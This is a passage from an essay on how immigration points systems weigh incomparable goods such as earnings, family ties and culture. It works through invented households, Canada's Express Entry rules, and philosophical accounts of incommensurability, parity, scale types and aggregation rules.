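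Chang replies with cases in which it is hard to believe that people just don't know which option is better. A person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find neither better, even after the tea is slightly improved, and nobody else knows more about how the drinks taste to that person. This example fits public decisions poorly. Cedar may know best what living near relatives means to Cedar, but that doesn't make any household the authority on who should get the place. Chang's other example is closer to a public decision. An appointments committee reads everything two philosophers have written, debates it at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang argues that this is positive evidence that neither has, and that anyone who thinks such committees are always mistaken should explain why careful people make the same mistake so often. The example has some force, but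 a committee that lacked a finer way to judge talent would reach the same conclusion.

More evidence helps when officers are unsure of the facts, such as whether Cedar's relatives intend to stay in the region. An agency can test whether uncertainty about the facts is the problem by giving officers files with every fact settled. If they still cannot rank the households, another study of earnings is unlikely to help.

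### Leaving the tie open

Suppose instead that Raz is right and the households are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains what follows using the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between optimising and maximising. An optimiser may choose only an option that is at least as good as every other, and so can choose neither Ash nor Cedar. A maximiser may choose any option that is not worse than any other, and so can choose either household. Raz similarly holds that there are good reasons for each choice and that those reasons justify it.

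Chang disagrees, arguing in *Hard Choices* (2017) that choosing between incomparable options, which she calls "plumping", lies outside reason altogether. Plumping is particularly awkward for an agency, because the losing household will ask why it lost. If the agency used a lottery, it could at least tell the household how the winner was picked, though not why the winner was the better choice.

Leaving ties open can also lead to a worse result over time. An agency might drop Ash, with a job offer of 47,500 euros, for Cedar, and later drop Cedar for Ash, whose offer has meanwhile fallen to 47,000. Neither swap replaces a household with a worse one, yet the agency ends up with a slightly worse version of the household it started with. John Broome, discussing a parallel problem about careers, argues that people may change their minds provided they disown the earlier choice. An agency that leaves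 ties open should therefore record how it settles each one, so that it can treat the next such pair the same way or admit that its policy has changed.

### Choosing by commitment

Chang herself thinks Ash and Cedar may be on a par, which she takes to be a fourth way for two options to compare. The difference between them has some size but does not favour either. She argues for this possibility with a chain of cases. She supposes that, by the small-improvement test, Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative and neither is more creative than the other. She then imagines a row of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. If one small step in one respect can never make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart is comparable with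 every sculptor in the row, including Michelangelo.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Similar steps could prove that nobody goes bald, since losing a single hair never makes the difference. Chang notes that small changes can affect comparability under some rules. If a household counts as better only when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on one, then households with scores of (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, but one more point on the first criterion puts the second household ahead. An agency that refuses all trade-offs may thus make households incomparable by its own rule.

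According to *Hard Choices*, people whose options are on a par can commit themselves to one of them. Someone torn between law and philosophy can gain a reason to become a lawyer by committing to financial security. Countries can do something similar. Canada's decision to support its Francophone minorities gives the ministry a reason to prefer French speakers, and a country without such a commitment would lack that reason.

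But Chang's commitments are private acts of will that a person can undo the next moment, and she distinguishes them from promises. Applicants who spend two years learning French because a grid rewards it need something closer to a promise. It is also unclear whose will should count. An individual officer who commits to family life would be imposing a personal preference, so the commitment has to come from someone with the authority to make it for the country.

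### When "better" is vague

Broome thinks apparent incomparability is vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that Ash is a better choice than Cedar.

Broome supports this with his collapsing principle: if it is false that Cedar is better than Ash, but not false that Ash is better than Cedar, then Ash is better. Suppose that Ash and Cedar are truly incomparable over some range of Ash's earnings. The top of that range should be vague, with a zone where it is false that Cedar is better and unsettled whether Ash is. But under the principle, Ash is better throughout that zone, so incomparability ends at an exact euro, which is hard to believe. Broome concludes that there is no such range and that it is only vague which is better.

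The collapsing principle is doubtful. In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson gives a counterexample and argues that the principle leads to a contradiction if there is any borderline case. Elson still defends the vagueness reading, without the principle, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*. Chang objects to that reading, arguing that people may draw the line for a vague word wherever they like, but a choice between careers stays hard even after everyone has agreed on how to use "better".

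A designer who accepts the vagueness reading can keep a range of weights and call one household better only if it wins under all of them. That is different from giving each household's total its own range. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), Chang argues that ranges of value cannot represent parity, and a short calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a household is better only when its whole range lies above the other's. Write A and C for Ash and Cedar, and A⁺ and C⁺ for the same households after a small improvement. Each improved household should beat its former self but not the other household. That requires

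top(A) < bottom(A⁺) ≤ top(C) < bottom(C⁺) ≤ top(A),

which is impossible, because top(A) would have to be less than itself. A range of weights avoids the problem because each set of weights applies to every household at once. Ash with a raise then beats Ash without one under every set, even if the order of Ash and Cedar varies.

A designer does not need to know which reading is right, because on all four a half-point lead is poor evidence that one household is the better choice. On three of them, no uniquely correct exchange rate decides between Ash and Cedar, and on the fourth, nobody knows what the rate is. A cut-off may be sensible for administrative reasons, but a candidate who falls one point below it did not necessarily deserve the place less.

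### Goods that people refuse to price

Some objections to scoring apply whether or not the goods can be ranked. Raz imagines a person being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks this is partly because being able to have companionship involves refusing to put a price on it. On this view, companionship need not be worth more than the money, and someone who would accept the offer is not irrational but has chosen a life without that kind of companionship.

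Chang answers with a similar story in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, in which a billionaire offers her a million dollars to end a friendship. She argues that refusing does not show that friendship and money are incomparable. Incomparability would hold in both directions, but people who would never sell a friend for money would gladly spend money to keep one. This suggests that friendship ranks above money, at least up to some very large amount.

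This reply supports the claim that the goods can be compared, but it does little to justify combining them in a weighted sum. If family life outranks money up to a threshold, a constant rate of 300 euros per family point is still wrong.

Raz's objection applies most clearly where applicants can raise their scores by giving up a relationship. In the earlier Canadian example, a candidate gained 29 points by leaving a spouse behind. Near the cut-off, such a couple faces a version of Raz's offer, with permanent residence in place of the money. The objection applies less clearly where an agency simply gives points for relatives, since that does not ask anyone to sell a relationship.

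Elizabeth Anderson objects that different goods call for different attitudes, so comparing their overall value may have no point. To value something, in her account, is to take a favourable attitude to it that survives reflection. A decent person who must choose between saving a dying mother and keeping a friendship asks what they owe to each, not which is worth more. Chang replies that people sometimes do need such comparisons, and an agency with one place and three applicants seems to be a good example. Still, it is useful for an agency to ask first what it owes to each applicant. If it already owes a place to a resident's child, it should not be comparing that child's claim with an engineer's salary.

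### Separate principles for separate goods

Michael Walzer argues in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that each social good has its own principle of distribution, which depends on what the good means to the people who share it. For example, medical care should go to the sick and honours to those who deserve them. Injustice arises when one good, usually money, lets people acquire the others. On this view, a single total score is a problem because high earnings can get an applicant a place that should have been decided on other grounds.

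Canada partly follows this idea by having separate economic and family classes, so applicants in one class do not compete directly with applicants in the other. However, the government still has to trade one good against the other when it sets the annual size of each class, because within a fixed total every extra place for a parent is one fewer for somebody else.

Walzer's approach is also harder to apply when people disagree about what a good means. People may see a place in a country as a job, a home or a share in a political community, and each meaning suggests a different principle for distributing it. Walzer treats membership as a good that existing members may largely distribute as they choose, within limits such as duties to refugees, so his theory leaves much of immigrant selection to politics.

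### The Yavapai and the Orme Dam

In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens treat putting things on a common scale as a social activity. They argue that turning different qualities into amounts of one thing takes work and changes what people notice and who has influence. Whatever the scale leaves out becomes easy to ignore. A group can also express its identity by refusing to put something on the scale.

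*The Struggle for Water* (Espeland, 1998) mainly examines the Orme Dam, which the US Bureau of Reclamation planned to build where two rivers meet near Phoenix, Arizona. The reservoir would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell reservation, where a small Yavapai community lived. The government offered money for the land, but the Yavapai refused to sell. They regarded the land as part of what made them Yavapai, so they did not think any price could measure its value.

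Older engineers at the Bureau had wanted the dam for years. Newer staff, many of them hired to meet environmental laws, wanted a fairer decision. They compared the dam with alternatives on a common set of factors, including the effects on the Yavapai. This still offended the Yavapai in one way, because it treated the loss of their land as something that enough benefits elsewhere could in principle outweigh.

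In 1981 the government chose a plan without the dam. The comparison probably helped the Yavapai by showing that other plans could also control floods and store water, though the Yavapai also campaigned hard, including a march to Phoenix. The case supports both sides, because the common scale misrepresented what the land meant to the people who lived on it but also weakened the position of the engineers who had never tested their preference for the dam this way.

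### Does every choice set an exchange rate?

Defenders of scoring reply that scarcity forces a choice anyway. An agency with one place cannot admit both Ash and Cedar, so it must give up some earnings or some family life. An officer who decides without a formula still applies weights, but applicants cannot object to them because nobody has written them down.

Some opponents of fixed weights accept much of this. In *The Specification Trap*, an essay on giving AI systems a fixed description of human values, Spizzirri (2026) argues that a system that keeps several goals separate must still act, and can then only apply an implicit weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a human. Spizzirri adds that hiding the weighting inside a trained model is worse, because even the designers cannot see it.

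A single choice does not establish a fixed rate of exchange between the goods, though the reply is right that every choice gives something up. If the agency picks Cedar over Ash using a weighted sum with culture at 0.2, the choice shows only that the weight on economy is below 0.383. The agency may not be using a weighted sum at all.

| Household | Economy | Culture | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 20 | 40 |
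| Cedar | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Elm | 75 | 10 | 20 |
| Fir | 5 | 40 | 70 |

Elm leads Fir by 70 points on economy and trails by 30 on culture and 50 on family, and Ash differs from Cedar by the same amounts. Any weighted sum that picks Cedar over Ash must therefore pick Fir over Elm. But an officer might reasonably pick Cedar, who can live on 26,000 euros a year, and reject Fir, whose 21,500 euros would not cover the rent. That officer is trading the criteria against each other, but not at a constant rate.

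Chang gives the related example of an emergency doctor who could save more lives by working twenty hours a day but works sixteen and sometimes has a good dinner. Chang argues that the doctor has not decided how many dinners a human life is worth, because what matters can differ from one choice to the next.

Officials running a large public programme have less freedom to vary their decisions. If they treat two similar applicants differently, they owe them an explanation, and a published rate makes it easier to give one. Consistency is a good reason for a ministry to adopt a rate, whether or not it had one all along. Publishing a weight is more honest than hiding it if officials actually apply it, but it can be less honest if they present the weight as a finding about how much family life is worth.

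### Can any weights be correct?

Spizzirri goes further, arguing from Berlin that there are no correct weights to find, even with better data, because basic values have no common measure. Records of what people chose cannot show what they ought to have chosen, and a fixed list of values goes out of date as the system using it changes the world. Spizzirri also argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. For example, collecting more data about choices does not help if those choices reflect conflicting values.

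In the first step, Spizzirri infers from the lack of a common measure that human values have no complete ranking, but goods can lack a common unit and still be ranked. Even if some pairs are incomparable, it does not follow that all weights are equally good. Whatever one thinks of Ash and Cedar, weights are plainly wrong if they put a household with an annual lunch with a second cousin ahead of one with excellent prospects on every other criterion. The argument is stronger against the idea of a single correct set of weights than against the idea that some weights are unacceptable.

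Spizzirri also limits the conclusion to what Spizzirri calls closed specifications, which stop responding to the activity they govern, and says that these often work well enough for limited tools under outside supervision. A points grid run by officials is fairly close to such a tool. Regular revision would not fully satisfy Spizzirri, who regards it as replacing one fixed picture with a newer one. But periods without change are useful to a ministry, because applicants need to know the rules.

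### Finding an option that is better on every value

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, ask whether an agent can resolve a conflict of values without assigning weights. In their opening example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange. Splitting it seems to give each less than they want, until they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The two resolve the conflict by describing the options in more detail, without agreeing on how to weigh one person's claim against the other's.

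London and Mohseni's theorem on dilemmas starts with two values and two options, each better on one value. The agent divides one option into two more specific versions that it had not considered. London and Mohseni assume that the agent's current score for the option equals the score it expects to give it after this closer look, so the agent cannot simply expect an improvement. They also assume that the agent's uncertainty already includes a range of outcomes in which one version beats both the other version and the rival option on both values. Under these assumptions, the closer look has a nonzero probability of revealing such a version. An agent that finds one can choose it whatever positive weights it gives the two values.

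This version of the invented case leaves out culture and treats Ash's scores as averages over towns. There is a one-in-four chance that Ash would go to a port town where relatives live and a suitable employer is hiring.

| Option | Economy | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 20 | 90 |
| Ash, town not specified | 90 | 40 |
| Ash in the port town | 96 | 94 |
| Ash elsewhere | 88 | 22 |

The averages match Ash's original scores, since 0.25 × 96 + 0.75 × 88 = 90 and 0.25 × 94 + 0.75 × 22 = 40. Once the agency separates the towns, Ash in the port town beats Cedar on both values, so nobody has to decide what a family point is worth in euros.

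The theorem is weaker than the example may suggest. It guarantees only a probability above zero, which can be one in a million, and its assumption about the agent's uncertainty already includes the possibility of a better option. The proof also refines only one of the two options. If the agency looked as closely at Cedar, it might find a village where Cedar's family score would be 98, and the conflict would return. Cedar also still loses the place, whereas both people in the orange example gain. The idea therefore suits placement better than selection. An agency with several towns to fill can sometimes give two households what each cares about most.

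Looking closely also takes time. London and Mohseni show that, if each refinement brings a smaller expected gain than the last, an agent should continue only while the gain outweighs the time and effort it takes. A ministry with thousands of candidates has to stop much sooner than an officer with three files, who can telephone employers in every town, but the ministry still has to rank the people whose claims conflict.

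## Turning each good into a number

A weighted sum can only add scores, so an agency first has to turn goods as different as a mason's wages and a grandmother's company into scores. In the invented case, the agency chose predicted yearly earnings as a proxy for economic contribution, set the ends of the scale at 20,000 and 50,000 euros, and drew a straight line between them. Any of these decisions can change who gets the place, even if the weights stay the same.

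### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) distinguish scales by what information their numbers represent and by which changes to the numbers preserve that information.

| Scale | What the numbers record | Harmless changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any change that keeps the order | Places in a race |
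| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | All of this, and how many times larger one amount is than another | Multiplying by a positive number | Length, mass |

Earnings in euros are on a ratio scale, since zero euros means no earnings. The economy score is on an interval scale, because a score of zero means earnings of 20,000 euros. Ash's score of 90 is 1.5 times Birch's 60, but Ash's earnings are only about 1.24 times Birch's.

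An interval scale is enough for a weighted sum, which ranks two households A and B by the difference between their totals:

S(A) − S(B) = w₁(x₁(A) − x₁(B)) + w₂(x₂(A) − x₂(B)) + w₃(x₃(A) − x₃(B)).

Moving the zero of a scale adds the same amount to both households' scores, so the difference between them stays the same. An ordinal scale is not enough, because it records the order of the households but not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose the officers can say only that Cedar comes first on family, Ash second and Birch third. Scores of 90, 40 and 20 fit that order, but so do 90, 75 and 20. With equal weights, switching to the second set raises Ash's total from 50 to 61.7, and Ash gets the place instead of Birch.

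If the family scores are on an interval scale, then 90, 40 and 20 mean that the step from Ash's family life to Cedar's is two and a half times the step from Birch's to Ash's. Hedden and Nebel set out conditions under which judgements about differences produce such a scale. One condition is that a level exists exactly halfway between any two others. An agency could therefore build a family scale by looking for midpoints. If people agree that having a sister in the same town is halfway between having no relatives nearby and living with the whole family, it scores 50. They may well disagree, in which case the agency can only rank the family situations.

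An agency could also rank the households on each criterion, but Hedden and Nebel point out that this discards information. If each household gets 2 points for coming first on a criterion, 1 for second and 0 for last, then Ash, Birch and Cedar all total 3, and they would still tie if Ash earned a million euros.

### Stretching the earnings scale

Suppose a new official thinks the earnings scale of 20,000 to 50,000 euros is too narrow and widens it so that it runs from 0 to 100,000. The weights stay equal and the households stay the same.

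| Household | Economy, old scale | Total, old scale | Economy, new scale | Total, new scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 50 | 47 | 35.7 |
| Birch | 60 | 56.7 | 38 | 49.3 |
| Cedar | 20 | 53.3 | 26 | 55.3 |

Cedar now gets the place instead of Birch. One economy point used to represent 300 euros a year and now represents 1,000, while the family and culture points have not changed. With equal weights, a 50-point difference in family score used to offset 15,000 euros of yearly earnings and now offsets 50,000.

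The official can restore the old order by multiplying the economy weight by 100/30 relative to the others. That makes the weights 0.625, 0.1875 and 0.1875, and the totals 40.6 for Ash, 44.4 for Birch and 42.5 for Cedar. Weights can be interpreted only together with their scales. A reader who saw only the weights might think that the agency now cared almost twice as much about earnings, although its policy would be the same.

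Stating the exchange rate in money is therefore more informative. If the economy scale spans R euros of yearly earnings, one family point offsets (w₃/w₁) × R/100 euros.

| Economy scale | Weights (economy / culture / family) | One family point | Cedar's 70-point family lead over Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000–50,000 | 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | €100 | €7,000 |
| €20,000–50,000 | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | €300 | €21,000 |
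| €20,000–50,000 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 | €900 | €63,000 |
| €0–100,000 | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | €1,000 | €70,000 |

Equal weights on the wide scale give family more value relative to earnings than a family weight of 0.6 does on the narrow scale. People are more likely to have a useful opinion about 21,000 euros than about a weight of one third.

The end points cause a different problem if the agency takes them from the applicants, giving 0 to the lowest applicant on each criterion and 100 to the highest. With only Ash, Birch and Cedar applying, Birch still wins under equal weights. A fourth household, Hazel, then applies with predicted earnings of 100,000 euros and the lowest scores on culture and family. Hazel comes third, but its earnings stretch the economy scale so much that Cedar overtakes Birch. Fixed end points prevent this, but the agency must then decide whether earnings above the top of the scale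 still add points.

### Can a ranking survive a change of units?

The choice of units can change the winner, which may seem troubling. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that appears to make this problem inescapable. It concerns criteria that fall into two or more groups, where scores in one group cannot be compared with scores in another. Khmelnitskaya assumes that a rule must rank all options for every possible set of scores, using only the scores. The rule must rank an option above any other that scores lower on every criterion, and it must not change abruptly when scores change slightly. The ranking must also stay the same after any change to one group's scale that is harmless for that type of scale. Any rule that meets all these demands ranks options by a single group of criteria and ignores the others, even when breaking ties.

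Hedden and Nebel reject the demand about harmless changes, because a change of units and a change in the world can alter bare numbers in the same way. If every economy score triples, the households' earnings may have moved further apart, or someone may have started counting in smaller units. A change of units should not affect the ranking, but a real change in earnings may. They propose ranking amounts, such as 300 euros, instead of numbers. A weight then has a unit too (so much per 300 euros of yearly earnings), and anyone who changes the scale must convert the weight.

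This answer does not require family life and earnings to be amounts of the same thing, an idea Hedden and Nebel also find implausible. It removes one argument that unlike goods cannot be combined, but it does not settle what exchange rate to use.

Canada recently added points for high-wage work to its scoring system. Singh (2026), in *New Express Entry Draw Expectations, CRS Cutoffs, And Trends For November 2026*, reported that the ministry was pausing invitation rounds for up to two weeks while it recalculated the scores in the pool. Because the new points changed what a total score represents, cut-offs from before November 2026 are hard to compare with later ones.

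### Steps, lines and diminishing returns

A straight line treats every extra 1,000 euros alike. If the economy score is meant to reflect how well a household can live, that is probably wrong, because 1,000 euros matters more to Cedar than to Ash. A logarithmic scale builds in such diminishing returns:

x₁ = 100 × ln(earnings / 20,000) / ln(50,000 / 20,000).

On this scale an extra 1,000 euros adds 4.1 points for Cedar and 2.3 for Ash, compared with 3.3 for both on the straight line. If the agency cares about tax revenue, the straight line is better. Euros measure earnings on a ratio scale, but the weighted sum adds up the value of those earnings, and equal increases in earnings need not add equal value.

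Many official grids use steps, which are easy to read and check. The step scale here gives 0 points below 30,000 euros, 50 from 30,000 to just under 40,000, and 100 from 40,000 up. The table shows economy scores, with totals under equal weights in brackets.

| Shape | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 90 (50) | 60 (56.7) | 20 (53.3) |
| Logarithmic | 93.2 (51.1) | 70.0 (60.0) | 28.6 (56.2) |
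| Steps | 100 (53.3) | 50 (53.3) | 0 (46.7) |

The steps turn Birch's win into a tie with Ash. They would also give a household earning 39,999 euros half the points of one earning 40,000.

A scale can award points for a credential that predicts lower earnings. Canada gives 15 points for one or two years of post-secondary study in the country and 30 for a degree of three years or more. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada reports that, among otherwise comparable immigrants, those with one or two years of Canadian college tend to earn slightly less than those who never studied in Canada, while those with a Canadian bachelor's degree or more earn slightly more. Of the candidates who received these points between 2023 and 2025, 76 per cent had the shorter college credential, so most of the awards were for study associated with slightly lower earnings.

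The slope can also depend on when the agency measures the outcome. The ministry finds that longer Canadian work experience goes with higher earnings in the first few years, but newcomers without it tend to catch up within three or four years. A score fitted to early earnings will therefore give that experience more points than one fitted to earnings over a whole career.

### Scoring the job instead of the pay

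Canada bases its new points for high-wage work on the median wage in the candidate's occupation, not on the candidate's own earnings. According to IRCC's *High-wage occupations and how we assess them* (2026), an occupation qualifies if its median wage in Canada is at least 1.3 times the national median, and there are higher levels at 1.5 and 2 times. Ing (2026), in *Immigration Minister Announces Major Changes to Express Entry Scoring for High-Wage Earners*, counts 66 occupations at the lowest level, 89 in the middle and 31 at the top. In its April proposal, the ministry gave bricklayers, engineers and physicians as examples of the three levels.

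Immigration News Canada (2026) puts the national median at 30.77 Canadian dollars an hour, which would place the thresholds at about 40, 46 and 62 dollars. A year of Canadian experience at these levels adds 20, 40 or 70 points. Between the lowest two thresholds, 20 points correspond to about 6 dollars an hour, so the 15 points for a sibling offset about 4.60 dollars. Between the upper two, they offset about 7.70 dollars. The difference in typical wage that a sibling offsets therefore varies along the scale, and an extra dollar within a level adds no points.

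The ministry could have scored individual earnings, a more accurate measure. It considers people's earnings in Canada as temporary residents one of the strongest predictors of their later earnings. But it proposed scoring occupations instead, because individual pay differs between men and women and between regions, and because people might work excessive hours in low-wage jobs to show a high income. It also expected that limiting job-offer points to high-wage jobs would reduce fraud, since many of these jobs need specialised skills that officers can verify.

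These are good reasons, but the proxy ignores what each person earns. IRCC's *2026 consultations on potential Express Entry reforms* (2026) says that everyone with experience in an occupation would be treated the same, whatever the reason for differences in their pay. Someone who earns 45 dollars an hour in an occupation with a median of 39 gets no high-wage points, while someone who earns 32 dollars in an occupation with a median of 41 gets 20. The proxy stops the pay gap between men and women who do the same job from affecting points, but not the gap that arises because women more often work in lower-paid occupations.

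It also changes what people have an incentive to fake, because extra hours no longer help but a more impressive job title might. Ing expects a trade in fake job offers, because an offer in a top-level occupation is worth 100 points and the ministry had not yet defined a qualifying offer when he wrote. The ministry lets an occupation keep the highest level its median wage reached in the past three years, so nobody immediately loses points when that wage dips slightly below a threshold.

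### Who counts as family?

To score family ties, a points system needs a list of relatives who count, a rule about where they must live and some way to tell whether living near them is good for the applicant. Canada's Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS) avoids most of this by giving a flat 15 points to a candidate with one or more siblings anywhere in the country. A brother in Halifax counts in full even if the candidate settles in Vancouver, more than 4,000 kilometres away.

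Any fixed list of relatives will miss some close ties. An aunt who raised the applicant may matter far more than a half-brother the applicant has met twice. The agency could let applicants name the people who matter to them, which would probably be more accurate if no points depended on their answers. Once points did, the agency would have to ask for proof, such as a former shared address or records of money sent, and families who fled without papers would score poorly.

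Having a relative nearby is also a weak measure of family unity. Some relatives never meet. If a woman is escaping a violent brother, his presence in a town is a reason to send her elsewhere, but a score that counts relatives adds points for it. When placing people, an agency can largely avoid this problem by privately asking both relatives whether they want to live near each other and counting only the ties that both confirm.

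An agency could score relatives by distance rather than simple presence, giving full points for a shared home, fewer for the same town and fewer still for the same region. The order is plausible, but the size of each step needs a separate argument. Moving from across town into a shared home may be a much bigger change when the relative is one's child than when it is an adult cousin, in which case one distance scale cannot serve for both.

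### What can stand in for a cultural practice?

The three obvious proxies for the chance to keep up a cultural practice are language, religion and the size of the local community.

Language is the easiest to test. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada finds that test results predict newcomers' earnings better than self-reported ability does. This supports testing language as a job skill, but it does not show that test results predict whether people will keep using a language at home or in a choir. Asking them might predict that better.

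Religion is a poor proxy because one label covers people who pray daily and people who never do. Two congregations of the same faith may differ in language or rite, so a newcomer may feel at home in only one. Refugees who fled religious persecution also have good reason to fear a government file that records their faith.

The score for community size depends heavily on the shape of the scale, even though the measure seems more neutral. Suppose an agency counts the speakers of a household's language in each region. A linear scale that runs from 0 points for no speakers to 100 points for 50,000 gives a region with 3,000 speakers 6 points. A logarithmic scale that starts at 5 speakers and adds 25 points for every tenfold increase gives the same region 69. The logarithmic scale seems more accurate, because the first few hundred speakers make far more difference to a newcomer than the last few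 hundred.

Sometimes the score should jump at a threshold. Traditional Jewish practice requires ten adults (ten men, in Orthodox communities) for certain prayers, so a tenth person can matter more than the next fifty. A school class in a minority language also needs enough children of about the same age. An agency could therefore count the activities a household could take part in, such as a weekly service or a language class, instead of the number of people. That would take more work, though a few telephone calls to each town might be enough.

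Counting people also favours communities that are already large. If an agency sends each household to the region with the most speakers of its language, the large communities grow and the small ones lose newcomers who might have sustained them. That may be acceptable if the culture score is meant to help the household, but it would be self-defeating if the score is meant to keep minority communities alive.

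### More decimals than the data can support

The totals of 56.7 for Birch and 53.3 for Cedar are less exact than they look. With equal weights on the original scale, Birch's lead is worth only 3,000 euros of yearly earnings, and a forecast could easily be wrong by more than that. If a model explains a share R² of the variation, its typical error is √(1 − R²) times the error from predicting the average for everyone. Picot and colleagues' full model had an R² of about 0.16, which gives a ratio of 0.92, so using all the information on the form reduces the typical error by only about 8 per cent.

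A ranking can turn tiny differences in points into very large consequences, because a candidate's rank in the pool matters much more than the number of points, as IRCC's *Express Entry* explains. In six rounds up to November 2025, each of which invited 1,000 people with Canadian work experience, the cut-off stayed between 531 and 534, according to Immigration News Canada's *New CEC Express Entry Draw On November 26 Sent 1,000 ITAs* (2025). A candidate who stayed at 530 would have missed all six, and no forecast of earnings is accurate enough to distinguish a candidate with 530 points from one with 531.

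Rounding totals to the nearest ten would better reflect the error in them, but it would create large groups of tied candidates and move the arbitrary line to the edge of each group. A fine scale may therefore still be the more practical way to rank candidates.

### When the score replaces the good

Tax records show what people earn, but no similar record shows whether sisters have dinner together. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), describes how things that are easy to count can take over. Value capture happens when people or groups with rich or still unformed values encounter a simplified version of them, usually a number, and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own situation. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up skipping dinner with friends to reach the daily target.

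Nguyen argues that institutional measures are particularly likely to be too narrow, because they must work the same way across a large organisation and stay stable over time. One example is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to rank countries. Its makers published it with a long report warning that it greatly oversimplified the quality of life. Governments largely ignored the report and competed to rise in the ranking, although no reward depended on it.

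Nguyen does not count the use of a proxy as value capture when people keep checking it against what they care about and are ready to change or drop it. By that standard, the ministry's 2026 review of its points was healthy, since the ministry checked whether each criterion still served its purpose. But it judged the sibling points only by economic outcomes. A criterion is at a disadvantage in any such review if nobody measures its other benefits, however large they are.

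Nguyen's remedy is for people to tailor their values to their circumstances. This suits an individual choosing a sport better than it suits a ministry, because officers who adapted the family score to each household would regain much of the discretion that points systems were meant to limit. A ministry can keep one scale for everyone and still test it, for example by visiting a sample of admitted households after a year and asking how often they see the relatives who earned them points.

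## Choosing the rule that combines the scores

Even if everyone accepts the scores of Ash, Birch and Cedar, the agency needs a rule that turns three scores into one decision. The weighted sum is a compensatory rule: a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another, and the exchange rate between criteria is the same for every household. Other rules limit or forbid such trade-offs, and which household is chosen depends on the rule.

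| Rule | What it assumes about trade-offs | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | A point is worth the same at every level | Birch |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | A point is worth more where the score is low | Birch |
| Floor of 25 on every criterion | Nothing makes up for a score below the floor | Nobody |
| Strict priority for family | Nothing makes up for any loss on family | Cedar |
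| Counting the criteria each household wins | Only the order matters, not the size of a lead | No answer |
| Reserved place | Candidates in different streams do not compete | Depends on the stream |
| Lottery | No remaining reason favours anyone | Each has one chance in three |

### Multiplying instead of adding

The geometric mean multiplies the scores, using the weights as exponents:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃.

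With equal weights, this is the cube root of the product of the three scores. Birch gets 47.6, Cedar 44.8 and Ash 41.6, the same order as under the weighted sum. But the exchange rate now depends on the household's scores. For small changes, one economy point offsets (w₁/w₃) × (x₃/x₁) family points. With equal weights, that is 4.5 family points for Cedar, whose earnings are low, and 0.44 for Ash.

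The geometric mean can therefore match both of the officer's preferences, for Cedar over Ash and for Elm over Fir, who could not have paid the rent. It gives Elm 24.7 and Fir 24.1. No weighted sum can match both preferences.

The geometric mean needs scales with a meaningful zero, because moving the zero can change the order of the households. If the economy score counts earnings from 0 euros instead of 20,000, Cedar gets the place. Changing a scale's unit doesn't affect the order, because it multiplies every household's result by the same factor. With a weighted sum, moving the zero doesn't affect the order, but changing a scale's unit can if the weights stay the same.

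Under the geometric mean, a zero on any criterion also makes the total zero. Two households earning exactly 20,000 euros, which scores zero, would both total zero even if one had far better family and cultural prospects. This violates the principle that an option is better overall if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend this principle against recent counterexamples. The geometric mean therefore suits criteria on which a very low score is a serious problem and nobody scores zero merely because of where the scale starts. The United Nations has used it for the Human Development Index since 2010, so that a country cannot easily make up for very poor health with high income.

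### Floors and what to do when nobody passes

A floor is a minimum score that a candidate must reach whatever their other scores. It suits cases where falling below some level defeats the purpose of the place, for instance if a household could not afford to live in the town. Even a floor of 25 on every criterion would exclude Ash on culture, Birch on family and Cedar on economy.

The agency therefore needs a fallback. If it lowers the floors until somebody passes, all three households pass together, because each has a lowest score of 20. The agency could compare their second-lowest scores, which are 60 for Birch, 50 for Cedar and 40 for Ash, and give the place to Birch. This comparison assumes that a score of 20 on culture is as bad as a score of 20 on family. The agency could also leave the place empty until the next round, which is easier to defend if the households can apply again.

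Using fewer floors does not avoid the difficulty. If the weights are equal, a floor of 25 on family alone eliminates Birch and Cedar wins, but Birch wins if the same floor applies only to economy or only to culture. The choice of which criteria have floors can therefore matter as much as the weights.

Canada combines floors with a sum. Candidates must meet a programme's minimum requirements before the CRS ranks them by total points. In its April 2026 paper, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada proposed merging three programmes into one with three floors: a high-school education, a year of skilled work, and level 6 of the Canadian Language Benchmarks in reading, writing, speaking and listening. It reported that immigrants at level 6 tend to earn 8 per cent more than those at levels 4 and 5, and that the gains are larger from level 7 up. This is evidence that language should count,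 but an 8 per cent difference is not a sharp drop, and a floor at level 6 would exclude even an excellent engineer who reached level 5 in writing.

Canada's 1974 rule set a minimum score for occupational demand, but an arranged job or a certified shortage could replace the missing unit.

### Strict priority

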